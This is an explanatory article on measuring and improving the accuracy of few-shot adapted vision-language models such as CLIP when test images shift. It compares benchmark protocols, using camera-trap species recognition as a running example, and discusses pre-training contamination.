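# Models adapted from a few labelled images: measuring and improving accuracy when the test data shift

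## The problem: a few labelled images, and test images that differ from them

Few-shot adaptation means fitting a pre-trained image model to a classification task with few labelled images, usually one to sixteen per class. Benchmarks commonly test the adapted model on images from the same source as the labelled ones. In practice, new images often come from a different camera, hospital or season, which can greatly reduce accuracy.

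Wildlife monitoring is a typical case. Camera traps are fixed cameras triggered by heat or movement, and one study may use hundreds. Suppose an ecologist labels sixteen photographs of each species from ten traps, adapts a model to them, and then runs it on photographs from traps in new places. The species are the same as before, but *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) notes that the camera angle, lighting, background and mix of animals can differ greatly from trap to trap.

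In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured how much a classifier's error rises at new camera-trap locations. They trained it to recognise fifteen kinds of animal, using images from ten of twenty locations in the American Southwest. It got 19.06% of images wrong at those ten locations on other days, and 41.04% wrong at nine new locations. Cropping each image to the animal lowered both error rates, but the error still more than doubled at the new locations, from 8.14% to 19.56%. The training set had 13,553 images, far more than sixteen per species, so plentiful labels did not prevent the drop in accuracy.

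The ecologist's labelled photographs form a support set. A shot is one labelled image per class, which makes this a 16-shot support set, and an adapted model is a pre-trained model after someone has used a support set on it, by any method. Write $p_S$ for the distribution that the support images come from, $p_T$ for a shifted distribution with the same classes, and $f$ for the classifier. In-distribution (ID) accuracy and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy are then

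$$A_{\text{ID}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_S}[f(x)=y], \qquad A_{\text{OOD}} = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim p_T}[f(x)=y],$$

where $x$ is a new image and $y$ its true label. The camera-trap dataset iWildCam has a test set for each. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, describe the ID set as photographs from the training cameras on different days, and the OOD set as photographs from other cameras. There are 243 training cameras and 48 others.

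"Out of distribution" here means different from the support set. Some papers use it to mean different from everything the model ever trained on. An image can easily differ from a support set of sixteen photographs per species and still resemble many images on the web. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the second meaning, which is hard to apply because most developers of vision-language models do not let outsiders inspect the training data.

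### How CLIP classifies an image

A model can be adapted from a few labelled images only because it has already learned a great deal from a very large collection of images. This earlier stage, called pre-training, produces an image encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into a vector of features.

CLIP is the standard example of a vision-language model. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. Its image encoder and text encoder produce vectors in the same space. They trained it in batches of $N = 32{,}768$ real pairs. The images and texts in a batch can be combined into $N^2$ pairs, and training raises the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) for the $N$ real pairs and lowers it for the other $N^2-N$.

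This training involves no fixed list of classes. To classify, one puts each class name into a short text such as "a photo of a coyote", and the text encoder turns that text into a vector $t_k$. The image encoder turns the image into a vector $v$. Call the cosine similarity between $v$ and $t_k$ $s_k$. With $K$ classes, the probability of class $k$ is a softmax over these similarities:

$$P(\text{class }k\mid x)=\frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+e^{s_2/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_K/\tau}}$$

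The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number that CLIP learns in pre-training. It affects how far apart the class probabilities are, but not which class has the highest. For example, with only two classes, an image might have similarity 0.28 to "coyote" and 0.25 to "bobcat". At $\tau=0.07$, the value at the start of CLIP's training, the probability of coyote is about 0.61. At $\tau=0.01$, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it is about 0.95.

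A model that works this way, from class names alone, is a zero-shot classifier. Radford and colleagues compared it with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the features of the frozen image encoder. On average over 20 datasets, the probe needed four labelled images per class to match the zero-shot classifier. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark of a thousand everyday categories, it needed sixteen. The number varied widely between datasets. A single image per class was enough to beat the zero-shot classifier on a flower dataset and on the satellite dataset EuroSAT, but on one dataset the probe needed an estimated 184. Radford and colleagues attribute the strength of class names to the fact that they specify a concept directly. The word "coyote" names the concept, while a photograph of a coyote also contains things like grass or a fence, and the learner has to work out which of these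 the label refers to.

### What can change between the labelled and the test images

The joint distribution of images and labels factors in two ways, $p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$. The usual kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

Under covariate shift the images change and the labelling rule does not:

$$p_S(x)\neq p_T(x), \qquad p_S(y\mid x)=p_T(y\mid x).$$

The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The images look different, but the labels keep their meaning. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* develops a classical statistical remedy for problems such as sample surveys, which is to weight each observation by $p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, how common its kind is in the target population relative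 to the sample. This requires the sample to include some of every kind of observation in the target population, so it can't help when the support set contains only photographs and the test images are cartoons.

Class frequencies can change too. *SHIFT15M* (2021), a fashion dataset built for studying several kinds of shift, defines target shift as a change in $p(y)$ while $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed. This is also called "label shift", "prior probability shift" and half a dozen other names, which *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) lists. Unlike covariate shift, it changes the correct class probabilities for ambiguous images. Suppose a coyote and a bobcat are equally likely to produce a particular blurred night photograph. If coyotes outnumber bobcats nine to one, the correct probability that the photograph shows a coyote is 0.9, but if the ratio is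 reversed, it is 0.1.

Lin and colleagues use the term semantic shift for test labels that never occur in training. ID and OOD accuracy, as defined above, do not cover this case. Few-shot papers often report tests of semantic shift and of OOD accuracy close together, so it helps to check which test a number comes from. *SD-LoRA* (2026), a method for adapting CLIP, has one test on classes absent from the support set. Its OOD accuracy comes from a separate test, in which the model adapts on ImageNet and then classifies four altered versions of it.

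Domain shift is the looser notion, and it describes the ecologist's situation best. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with shifts from real applications, treat all the data as a mixture of domains. A domain $d$ might be one camera or one hospital, with its own distribution $P_d$, and the training and test data mix the domains in different proportions:

$$p^{\text{train}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{train}}P_d, \qquad p^{\text{test}}=\sum_d q_d^{\text{test}}P_d.$$

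Koh and colleagues call the problem domain generalization when none of the test domains appear in training, as with new camera traps, and subpopulation shift when all of them appear but in different proportions. The definition also allows $p(y\mid x)$ to change. For example, two hospitals may use different criteria to separate healthy from diseased tissue, in which case even a model that perfectly reproduced the first hospital's judgement would score badly at the second.

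In practice, moving to new locations mixes these kinds of shift, so identifying which one raised the error takes care. Beery and colleagues compared the class frequencies at their old and new locations, found them similar overall, and concluded that frequencies probably did not explain the doubled error. Backgrounds and lighting are therefore likelier causes.

### Three distributions and the gaps between them

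The pre-training data form a third distribution, alongside the support set and the test data, and there is a gap between each pair. The gap between the pre-training data and the support set affects how well the encoder's features suit the task. The gap between the support set and the test data is the shift that OOD accuracy measures. The gap between the pre-training data and the test data determines whether the "unseen" test images resemble those the model has already learned from.

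Replacing one distribution can change two gaps, so a study has to keep many factors fixed to show which gap it tested.

Beery and colleagues varied the gap between support and test data by changing the test locations while keeping the same training images and the same network, pretrained on ImageNet. Both test sets were raw camera-trap output from one region, so neither should be much closer to ImageNet than the other. In *Bridging Few-Shot Learning and Adaptation*, Bennequin, Bouvier and colleagues (2021) built few-shot tests around this gap and named it support-query shift, "query" being the usual word for the images to classify. In one of their examples, they add noise to the support images and change the contrast of the query images. They distinguish this from the older term "cross-domain few-shot learning", in which the support and query images share a distribution but come from a different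 domain than the large set used for earlier training.

*Are We Really Doing Few-Shot Learning?* (Galan-Cuenca, Saval-Calvo and Gallego, 2026) studies few-shot learning with no shift between support and test images, and varies only the pre-training. Pre-training on other classes from the same visual domain raised accuracy by an average of 33.41 percentage points over no pre-training, compared with 23.75 points for labelled data from a different domain. But the choice of outside source mattered a lot, and a well-chosen one can beat pre-training within the domain. On handwritten characters, with twenty classes and five shots, accuracy ranged from 45.5% to 72.6% depending on the outside source, compared with 61.7% for pre-training within the domain.

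Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) studied the gap between pre-training and test data in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*. They trained CLIP on natural images only and found that this made it noticeably worse on the unchanged test sets of sketches and other artistic renditions.

Ramanujan and colleagues also varied the pre-training data, but with a real shift between training and test cameras. They found that pre-training on ImageNet's 600 classes of objects made the final model as robust to new cameras as pre-training on its 400 classes of animals, even though the task was to recognise animals. Galan-Cuenca and colleagues found a strong effect of the source domain, but the two studies measured different things. Ramanujan and colleagues trained on about 130,000 camera-trap images and compared OOD performance with what ID performance would predict. Galan-Cuenca and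 colleagues had a handful of labels per class and measured accuracy within one domain. With so few labels, the features have to come almost entirely from pre-training, so it makes sense that their origin would matter more.

### What adaptation has to beat

*Generalizing Vision-Language Models to Novel Domains* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts most ways of using a support set by the part of the model that changes. A linear head is a new classifier on top of the frozen features, and an adapter is a small extra module that adjusts those features before classification. Prompt tuning learns a few input vectors that replace hand-written words such as "a photo of a". Fine-tuning changes either all of the encoder's weights or a small added set. With a multimodal language model, which accepts images and text together, the labelled images can also go into the prompt as examples, without any training.

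The ecologist could avoid the shift by labelling new photographs at every new site. Bennequin and colleagues mention this option but note that people would have to select and annotate images again each time the data shift. Without new labels, the ecologist needs to know whether adaptation raises, lowers or does not change OOD accuracy compared with the zero-shot classifier.

One can answer it image by image. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?*, call an adaptation beneficial where it turns a wrong zero-shot prediction into a right one, harmful where it turns a right one into a wrong one, and negligible otherwise. The change in accuracy is then simply

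$$A_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{adapted}}-A_{\text{OOD}}^{\text{zero-shot}}=\text{share beneficial}-\text{share harmful}.$$

Jiang and colleagues found that adjusting the model to each unlabelled test image was beneficial in fewer than one case in ten on ImageNet and EuroSAT. That proportion may not hold for adaptation to support sets, but there too, an unchanged OOD accuracy may mean either that adaptation did nothing or that it corrected 12% of the predictions and made another 12% wrong. The difference could be serious for a rare species.

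All three outcomes occur in practice. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a relative of CLIP for identifying organisms, at 546 camera traps. Without adaptation, its accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps but was only 50–80% at another 162. At twenty traps, they then fine-tuned it on all the labelled images up to a given date and tested it on the period that followed. These support sets were larger and far less balanced than sixteen images per species, and the shift was over time at a fixed site. Fine-tuning lowered average accuracy from 75.8% to 53.2%, with a drop at every one of the twenty traps. Training a small set of added weights instead, and correcting for the imbalance between species, gave an average of 82.2%. This method was still less accurate than the zero-shot classifier at five traps,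 including four of the six where the zero-shot classifier had been strongest. The largest gains came at traps where the zero-shot classifier had been weak.

The shift does not explain all of that first collapse. Jeon and colleagues trained on labelled images from every period at a trap, so that the training and test images covered the same dates. Plain fine-tuning was still less accurate than the zero-shot classifier at 214 of the 546 traps, so at those traps it failed even without the shift. An OOD score alone would not show whether the shift caused a failure. That also requires the ID accuracy of both the adapted model and the zero-shot classifier.

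## Choosing test data that match the expected shift

Researchers commonly test the robustness of adapted models in one of six ways. The tests differ in where their support and test images come from, and therefore in which gaps they vary between pre-training, support and test data, although their scores look alike in a results table.

### Adapting on ImageNet and testing on its variants

Zhou, Yang and colleagues set the pattern for most few-shot work on CLIP in *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models* (2021). They introduced CoOp, a prompt-tuning method, trained it on sixteen images from each of ImageNet's thousand classes, and tested it without further changes on four datasets that share ImageNet's class names: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. *Feature Projection Learning for Better Vision-Language Reasoning* (2026) still uses this design.

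ImageNetV2 has the mildest shift of the four. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to repeat the process used to build ImageNet's own test set. They collected Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period to the originals and asked paid online workers to pick out the ones that showed a given class. They then chose ten images per class that workers had picked about as often as the original test images. Models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy on the new set. Accuracy on the new set was close to a linear function of accuracy on the original, $\text{new}=1.11\times\text{original}-20.2$ in percent, so a model with 75% on the original set would get about 63% on the new one.

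Recht and colleagues also drew two easier test sets from the same pool of candidates. With images that at least 70% of workers had picked, the average drop shrank from 11.8 points to 3.2. Accuracy rose by 2.1 points when they used the ten most-picked images in each class. Choosing differently among correctly labelled photographs from one website thus changed accuracy by 14 points, so a paper that uses ImageNetV2 should name the version. How much of the 11.8-point drop comes from a real change in the images is disputed, and Engstrom and colleagues later estimated it at less than 3.6 points.

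ImageNet-Sketch involves a much larger change. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name, accepting only black-and-white results. They took 100 results per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand, aiming for 50 images per class. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies, so some classes have fewer independent images than their count suggests.

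ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") has 30,000 images of paintings, cartoons, embroideries, sculptures and other renditions. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) explains that it covers only 200 classes partly because artists depict some things far more than others. Renditions of strawberries, for example, were easier to find than renditions of radiators. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from an earlier dataset, without the mirrored duplicates. That dataset appears to be ImageNet-Sketch, which contains flipped copies, so accuracy on the two datasets is not independent evidence.

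ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that an existing model misclassified. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded images for 200 classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and other sites, and ran two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network, on ten crops of each image. They discarded an image if either version classified any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most fifteen images of each kind of confusion, such as a Persian cat classified as a lynx, and picked clear photographs by hand. These three steps cut the dragonfly images from 81,413 to 8,925, then 1,452, then 80. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students could classify about 90% of them.

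Because of this selection, a model's score on ImageNet-A depends partly on how far its mistakes overlap with those of one 2015 network, ResNet-50. The score does not estimate accuracy on any collection of photographs that a user would meet. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images were close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that point accuracy rose steeply.

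ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R cover only 200 classes each, so their scores need a baseline on the same classes. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a common mid-sized version, got 66.7% on ImageNet and 74.0% on ImageNet-R. These two scores aren't directly comparable, because the full ImageNet includes similar classes, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers, while ImageNet-R uses classes chosen to be harder to confuse. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) restricts predictions to the 200 ImageNet-R classes, both on ImageNet-R and on the ordinary ImageNet test images of those classes. ImageNet-A needs its own baseline because its set of 200 classes is different.

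Most papers summarise the four sets in one average, which can hide where a gain comes from. With the same encoder and sixteen learned vectors, CoOp beat the zero-shot classifier by 5.2 points on ImageNet and 3.4 on ImageNetV2, but by less than 0.7 on each of the other three. About two thirds of its gain in average OOD accuracy came from the set most like ordinary ImageNet. Averages can also hide the source of a gain when methods are compared. *MSGCoOp* (2025) reports an average 0.14 points above an earlier method, MaPLe. The new method led by 0.47 points on ImageNetV2 and 0.09 on ImageNet-Sketch, tied on ImageNet-A, and was 0.04 points behind on ImageNet-R. Differences this small are not a good reason to prefer a method for a task with a strong shift.

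The protocol varies the gap between support and test data, but the gap between pre-training and test data also differs across the four test sets, because web images like those CLIP learned from can include sketches and cartoons. All four sets show everyday things, so a hospital or an ecologist can't use them to estimate how much a new scanner or camera will affect accuracy.

A less common benchmark, DOSCO-2k, is somewhat closer to the ecologist's problem because it tests changes in context instead of artistic style. Its makers used a network trained on pictures of places to detect context in seven recognition datasets. Each dataset has 1,600 training and 400 validation images. Zhou and colleagues used the validation images to choose the final version of each model, which someone with only sixteen labels per class could not do.

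### Leaving one domain out

A second protocol uses datasets that are already divided into domains. The researcher sets one domain aside for testing, adapts the model on labelled images from all the others, and repeats this until each domain has been the test set. The published score is usually the average across the test domains.

Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance*, used the protocol on several standard collections:

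| Dataset | Classes | Domains |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 | photographs, art paintings, cartoons, sketches |
| OfficeHome | 65 kinds of office item | 4, including artistic images, clip art and product pictures |
| DomainNet | 345 | 6, from quick doodles to photographs |
| TerraIncognita | 10 classes of animal pictures | 4 camera-trap locations |

The experiments used eight or sixteen shots for adaptation on OfficeHome and DomainNet, but all the training images on PACS and TerraIncognita, so the camera-trap results on TerraIncognita are not few-shot results. The number of shots can also be counted in different ways. If sixteen shots means sixteen images per class in each domain, adapting on three PACS source domains uses 48 images per class.

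Having more than one domain in the support set makes adaptation easier. With photographs, paintings and cartoons of the same seven classes, a method can learn which features remain useful across styles. A hospital that has labelled only its own scans lacks that information, so results from this protocol may overestimate the accuracy it would get.

Averages can also hide large differences between domains. On DomainNet, Li and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP classified 82.9% of photographs correctly and 13.7% of doodles. Fine-tuning on eight shots and averaging the old and new weights raised accuracy on paintings from 61.7% to 66.2% but left accuracy on infographics almost unchanged, at 46.3% compared with 46.4%. PACS has almost no room for improvement, because zero-shot CLIP averaged 96.2% and the best method 97.6%. TerraIncognita is much harder. Zero-shot accuracy ranged from 23.4% at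 one location to 50.8% at another, so four locations are too few to predict accuracy at a fifth with any confidence.

Li and colleagues also built a larger benchmark, ImageNet-DG, because they found the existing ones too small to test models like CLIP properly. The support images come from ImageNet's training images, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNetV2. The test sets are ImageNet-A (7,500 images), ImageNet-R (30,000) and the ordinary ImageNet test images (50,000). For each test set, they kept only the support classes that also occur in it, which avoids the mismatch between 200 and 1,000 classes.

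The benchmark has two weaknesses. ImageNet's training images are among the sources, so the test on ordinary ImageNet images largely measures ID accuracy, and the average over the three tests mixes it with OOD accuracy. And if ImageNet-R's line drawings come from ImageNet-Sketch, some test drawings may also be in the pool of support images. At sixteen shots, one fine-tuning method, CLIPood, got 77.2% on ImageNet-R when it learned from ImageNet alone and 81.1% with all three sources, while its accuracy on ImageNet-A went from 50.4% to 49.8%. The gain on ImageNet-R may have come from learning what sketches look like, which is legitimate, or from training on some of the test images. Repeating the test without the shared drawings would distinguish the two explanations.

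### Field data

The third option is to use data in which the shift arose in practice. *WILDS*, the collection by Koh and colleagues, has the best-known examples. Besides iWildCam, it includes Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose test images come from hospitals absent from training, and FMoW, a satellite dataset whose test images come from later years than its training images. FMoW also allows comparisons between regions of the world.

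In these datasets, the support and test data differ in ways that users encounter in practice. However, the standard versions use the whole training set, so a few-shot study has to draw its own support sets, and two studies of "16-shot iWildCam" may have drawn them quite differently. One may have taken a species' sixteen photographs from sixteen cameras and the other from a single camera. The single-camera set contains far less variety and makes the shift to new cameras larger.

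Drawing the same number of images for each class also changes the class frequencies, $p(y)$. A camera may record hundreds of deer for each bobcat, but a 16-shot support set has sixteen of each. The support set therefore differs from the test data in $p(y)$ even when both come from the same cameras.

Species frequencies also vary from place to place, and this alone can look like a loss of robustness. Suppose a model recognises 90% of deer and 50% of bobcats at every camera. Its accuracy is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.5=0.82$ where 80% of the animals are deer and the rest are bobcats, but $0.3\times0.9+0.7\times0.5=0.62$ where only 30% are deer. Accuracy is twenty points lower in the second place, although the model recognises each species equally well in both. Comparing accuracy species by species removes this effect, provided that the test set has enough photographs of each.

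It is hard to tell from field data which change lowered a model's accuracy, because several things can change at once. A new hospital may have a different scanner, a different staining method and different patients.

### Support-query shift

Few-shot researchers have long tested models on thousands of small tasks, or episodes, each with its own classes and support set. Bennequin and colleagues added a shift inside each episode by drawing the support and query images from two different domains. The support set has one or five labelled images for each of a few classes. The model has trained only on other classes and domains.

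They made three datasets this way. Two use small photographs from CIFAR-100 and *mini*ImageNet, and their domains are artificial changes such as noise, blur and altered contrast. The third, FEMNIST-FewShot, contains handwritten characters, and each writer is a domain. Many writers supplied fewer than two examples of most letters, so its tests use one support image and one query image per class.

The shift harms methods that compare distances between features. A prototypical network, a standard few-shot method, averages the support features of each class into a prototype and assigns each query image to the class with the nearest prototype. If noise or contrast moves all the query features to another part of feature space, the nearest prototype may belong to the wrong class.

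Bennequin and colleagues correct for this with optimal transport, a mathematical method for matching two distributions at the lowest total cost. Let $z_i$ be the features of the $n_S$ support images and $z'_j$ those of the $n_Q$ query images. With equal weight for every image in a set, the transport plan $\pi^*$ solves

$$\min_{\pi\ge 0}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\lVert z_i-z'_j\rVert^2 \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_j\pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_S},\quad \sum_i\pi_{ij}=\frac{1}{n_Q}.$$

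Each support image then moves to the weighted average of the query images matched with it,

$$\hat z_i=\frac{\sum_j\pi^*_{ij}z'_j}{\sum_j\pi^*_{ij}},$$

and the method computes the prototypes from these new positions. In practice, an extra term makes the plan smoother and faster to compute.

As a one-dimensional example, suppose a coyote support image lies at 0 and a bobcat support image at 1, and a new camera adds 10 to every feature, so that a coyote query lies at 10 and a bobcat query at 11. Without transport, both queries are nearest to the bobcat at 1. Matching 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 gives a total squared distance of $100+100=200$, while the opposite matching gives $121+81=202$. The transport plan is the matching with the smaller total, so the prototypes move to 10 and 11 and the model classifies both queries correctly.

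However, the constraint on the weights can cause errors when the query images are unevenly split between classes. Suppose both queries show coyotes, at 10 and 10.2. Half of the total weight still has to go from the bobcat to some query, so the bobcat prototype moves to 10.2 and the model labels that coyote a bobcat. The benchmark does not expose this problem because its episodes, unlike camera-trap data, have the same number of query images in each class.

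On the benchmark itself, the method raised five-shot accuracy on *mini*ImageNet from 47.6% for the plain prototypical network to 59.9%. Part of that gain came from transductive batch normalisation, a simpler step that rescales features using statistics from the test images. Accuracy was 53.7% with this step alone and 55.2% with transport alone. With one shot, transport added almost nothing to the rescaling when Bennequin and colleagues used transport throughout training (40.5% compared with 40.4%), but accuracy reached 44.8% when they used it only at test time. On the handwritten characters, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 93.6%, but this test was unusually favourable to the method because each class occurs exactly once among the queries.

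Bennequin and colleagues also ran the test without a shift, as more studies should. The five-shot model scored 75.2% without the shift and 59.9% with it, so the shift still lowered accuracy by about fifteen points even after alignment.

Jiang, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *PGADA*, argue that small disturbances in the images can mislead the transport plan. They train a generator to alter images so that their features move as far as possible while the class stays recognisable, and then train the encoder on the altered images. They also smooth the plan further, so that each support image draws on more queries. These changes raised one-shot accuracy on *mini*ImageNet from 40.5% to 55.4%, and five-shot accuracy to 67.3%. But the training can also include unlabelled images from the test set, so some of the gain may not come from the generator. MixUp, a standard technique that blends pairs of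 training images, reached 43.0% with one shot, also above the original transport method.

In these benchmarks, all the query images in an episode share one kind of shift. *Dual Adversarial Alignment for Realistic Support-Query Shift Few-shot Learning* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) varies the shift from image to image, so one query may be foggy and the next noisy. This is closer to a real stream of photographs, although the damage is still artificial. The paper's method adds a "repairer" network that learns to undo the damage before classification.

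Support-query shift isolates the gap between support and test data better than any other protocol here. But the published scores come mostly from small networks that had not been trained on the test classes. CLIP's training data include most everyday classes in some form, so the episode design is more useful to CLIP users than the scores. Transport and transductive normalisation need a batch of test images at once, so they cannot be used where each image must be classified immediately.

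### Cross-domain few-shot learning

Cross-domain few-shot learning involves no shift between support and test images, despite its name. *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning via Multi-View Collaborative Optimization with Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a benchmark of seven specialised datasets to measure how well CLIP adapts to unusual images. The datasets include images of 40 skin diseases, 12 classes of tissue pathology, 12 classes of images of the back of the eye, 45 classes of satellite scene and 6 types of defect in rolled steel. The model adapts to each dataset using 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 images per class, then classifies that dataset's full test set.

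This protocol varies only how far the support and test data, taken together, are from the pre-training data, so it measures ID accuracy. That is useful to a dermatologist who wants to know whether CLIP can learn skin diseases from sixteen photographs of each, but it doesn't show whether the adapted model will work at a neighbouring clinic. ID accuracy can be much higher than accuracy under a shift. In the no-shift test by Bennequin and colleagues, which is equivalent to this protocol, accuracy was 75.2%, compared with 59.9% under a shift.

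Papers do not use the term "cross-domain" consistently. *MSGCoOp*, for example, puts its tests on the four ImageNet variants under the heading "Cross-Domain Generalization". The reliable way to tell what kind of test a paper ran is to look up where the support images came from. If a cross-domain dataset records the hospital or device for each image, one can also use it to test OOD accuracy, by drawing the support set from some hospitals or devices and testing on the rest.

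### Shifts of increasing strength

Most of the protocols above test each kind of shift at only one strength, which can hide large differences between models at greater strengths. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) added noise to images of handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained many models on clean and very slightly noisy images and tested them at every step. At step 4, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training got 97.4% right and one trained with a method called spectral decoupling got 97.8%, but at step 6 they got 54.8% and 76.5%.

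Robustness to a strong shift does not guarantee robustness to a mild one either. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also did well on slightly noisy ones, but adding strongly rotated digits to the training set could reduce accuracy on slightly rotated ones. The same happened with photographs that Li and colleagues darkened and made grainier to imitate low light, and training on the most heavily altered photographs reduced accuracy even on clean images.

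Pre-training did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on CLIP's features and compared them with networks trained from scratch on the digits. Both did equally well on clean digits, but at the first noise level, probes on CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder scored more than 40 points lower than the networks trained from scratch. Under rotation, the pre-trained models were only slightly worse at small angles and much better at large ones. They suspect that this kind of noise was rare in CLIP's pre-training data, whereas rotated objects were common. The probes were trained on full training sets, so their accuracy under these shifts at sixteen shots remains to be measured.

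ImageNet-C is a ready-made set of photographs with 19 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, blur, simulated weather and compression, each at several levels of severity. Papers often report one average over all kinds and levels, which hides how accuracy changes with severity.

However, testing on artificially damaged images is a poor substitute for testing on images from a different source. Taori and colleagues evaluated their models in 213 test conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones. Graded tests are most useful when the user expects one particular change that can be imitated well, such as lower resolution or less light.

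### Choosing for the camera traps

| Protocol | Gap varied | Usual shots | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to its variants | Support to test; distance from pre-training also differs between sets | 16 | Specialised images, new cameras or devices |
| Leave one domain out | Support to test | 8 or 16; often all images on PACS and TerraIncognita | Users with a single source; domains hidden in the average |
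| Field data (WILDS) | Support to test, often with class frequencies | Full training set; few-shot studies draw their own | Which of several changes caused the loss |
| Support-query shift | Support to test | 1 or 5 | Unequal class frequencies; mostly artificial shifts |
| Cross-domain few-shot | Pre-training to support and test together | 1 to 16 | Any shift after adaptation |
| Graded shifts | Support to test, in steps | Full training set | Natural changes of source |

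The ecologist has sixteen photographs of each species from ten traps and wants to know how accurate an adapted model will be at new traps. The ImageNet variants test other shifts, such as from photographs to embroidery, that won't occur at camera traps. A cross-domain benchmark would show only whether CLIP can learn the species. TerraIncognita tests the shift to new locations but has only four of them, so iWildCam is better for comparing methods before labelling more photographs.

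The standard ID test set of iWildCam covers all 243 training cameras, so it needs to change if the support set comes from only ten of them. Photographs from the other 233 are then out of distribution, and ID accuracy should be measured only on photographs that the same ten cameras took on other days. The 48 separate test cameras can supply the OOD accuracy. The comparison should keep only species that occur in the support set and in both test sets, for the same reason that ImageNet-A needs a 200-class baseline. Repeating the comparison with other groups of ten cameras shows how much the result depends on which cameras the ecologist chose.

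This rehearsal can help to choose a method, but it can't give the accuracy for the ecologist's own region and species. To estimate that, the ecologist could hold out two of the ten traps, adapt the model on the other eight, and rotate which two are held out. With thirty species there are 480 labelled photographs, so each pair of traps would supply about 96 for testing. At an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error would be about plus or minus nine points if the photographs were independent. The real margin is probably wider, because photographs from one trap share a background.

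It is better to keep all ten traps for the support set and label a few hundred photographs from as many new traps as possible for testing. The ecologist should draw these at random from what each camera recorded, so that common and rare species appear in their natural proportions, and add more photographs of the rare species for a separate score by species. Photographs taken at the original ten traps on other days provide the ID accuracy. If the new traps are in darker forest, copies of these ID photographs darkened in several steps can show how dark an image can get before the model starts to fail.

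## Checking whether the model saw the test domain in pre-training

A test set that differs from the support set may still resemble the pre-training data. Sample contamination means the pre-training data contain copies or near copies of test images. Domain contamination means the pre-training data contain other images of the same kind, such as other sketches when the test set consists of sketches. Deleting duplicates removes sample contamination but can leave most domain contamination in place.

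Contamination doesn't make a model worse. An ecologist benefits if a model does well at new camera traps because its pre-training data included thousands of trap photographs. Contamination is a problem when someone uses a benchmark score to predict accuracy under a different shift. For example, a high score on sketches that resemble the pre-training data is a poor guide to accuracy on kinds of images the model wasn't trained on.

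### Duplicates of test images

CLIP's developers looked for duplicates in 2021. They ran a duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and split each one into images with a near copy in the pre-training data and images without. If a share $o$ of the test images have copies, the copies inflate accuracy by

$$A_{\text{all}}-A_{\text{clean}}=o\,(A_{\text{overlap}}-A_{\text{clean}}).$$

The median overlap was 2.2%, and overall accuracy rarely moved by more than 0.1 points. The largest increase was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap, which implies that CLIP was about five points more accurate on the copied images than on the rest. Accuracy rose by only 0.2 points on a dataset for guessing the country where a photograph was taken, despite 21.5% overlap, perhaps because the copies' captions often did not include the place.

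CLIP's developers could not check how many duplicates their detector missed among 400 million images. The copied and uncopied test images may also differ in difficulty. In one video dataset, many of the "copies" were black frames between scenes, and accuracy was about 20 points lower on them. A bigger limitation is that comparing the two groups can't reveal domain contamination. If CLIP learned from many sketches, it will do better on both groups in a sketch dataset, and the difference between them may stay near zero.

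One result did suggest that seeing the domain in pre-training matters. CLIP's developers found almost no images like MNIST's handwritten digits in the pre-training data, and zero-shot CLIP got only 88% of those digits right, which was worse than a logistic regression on the raw pixels.

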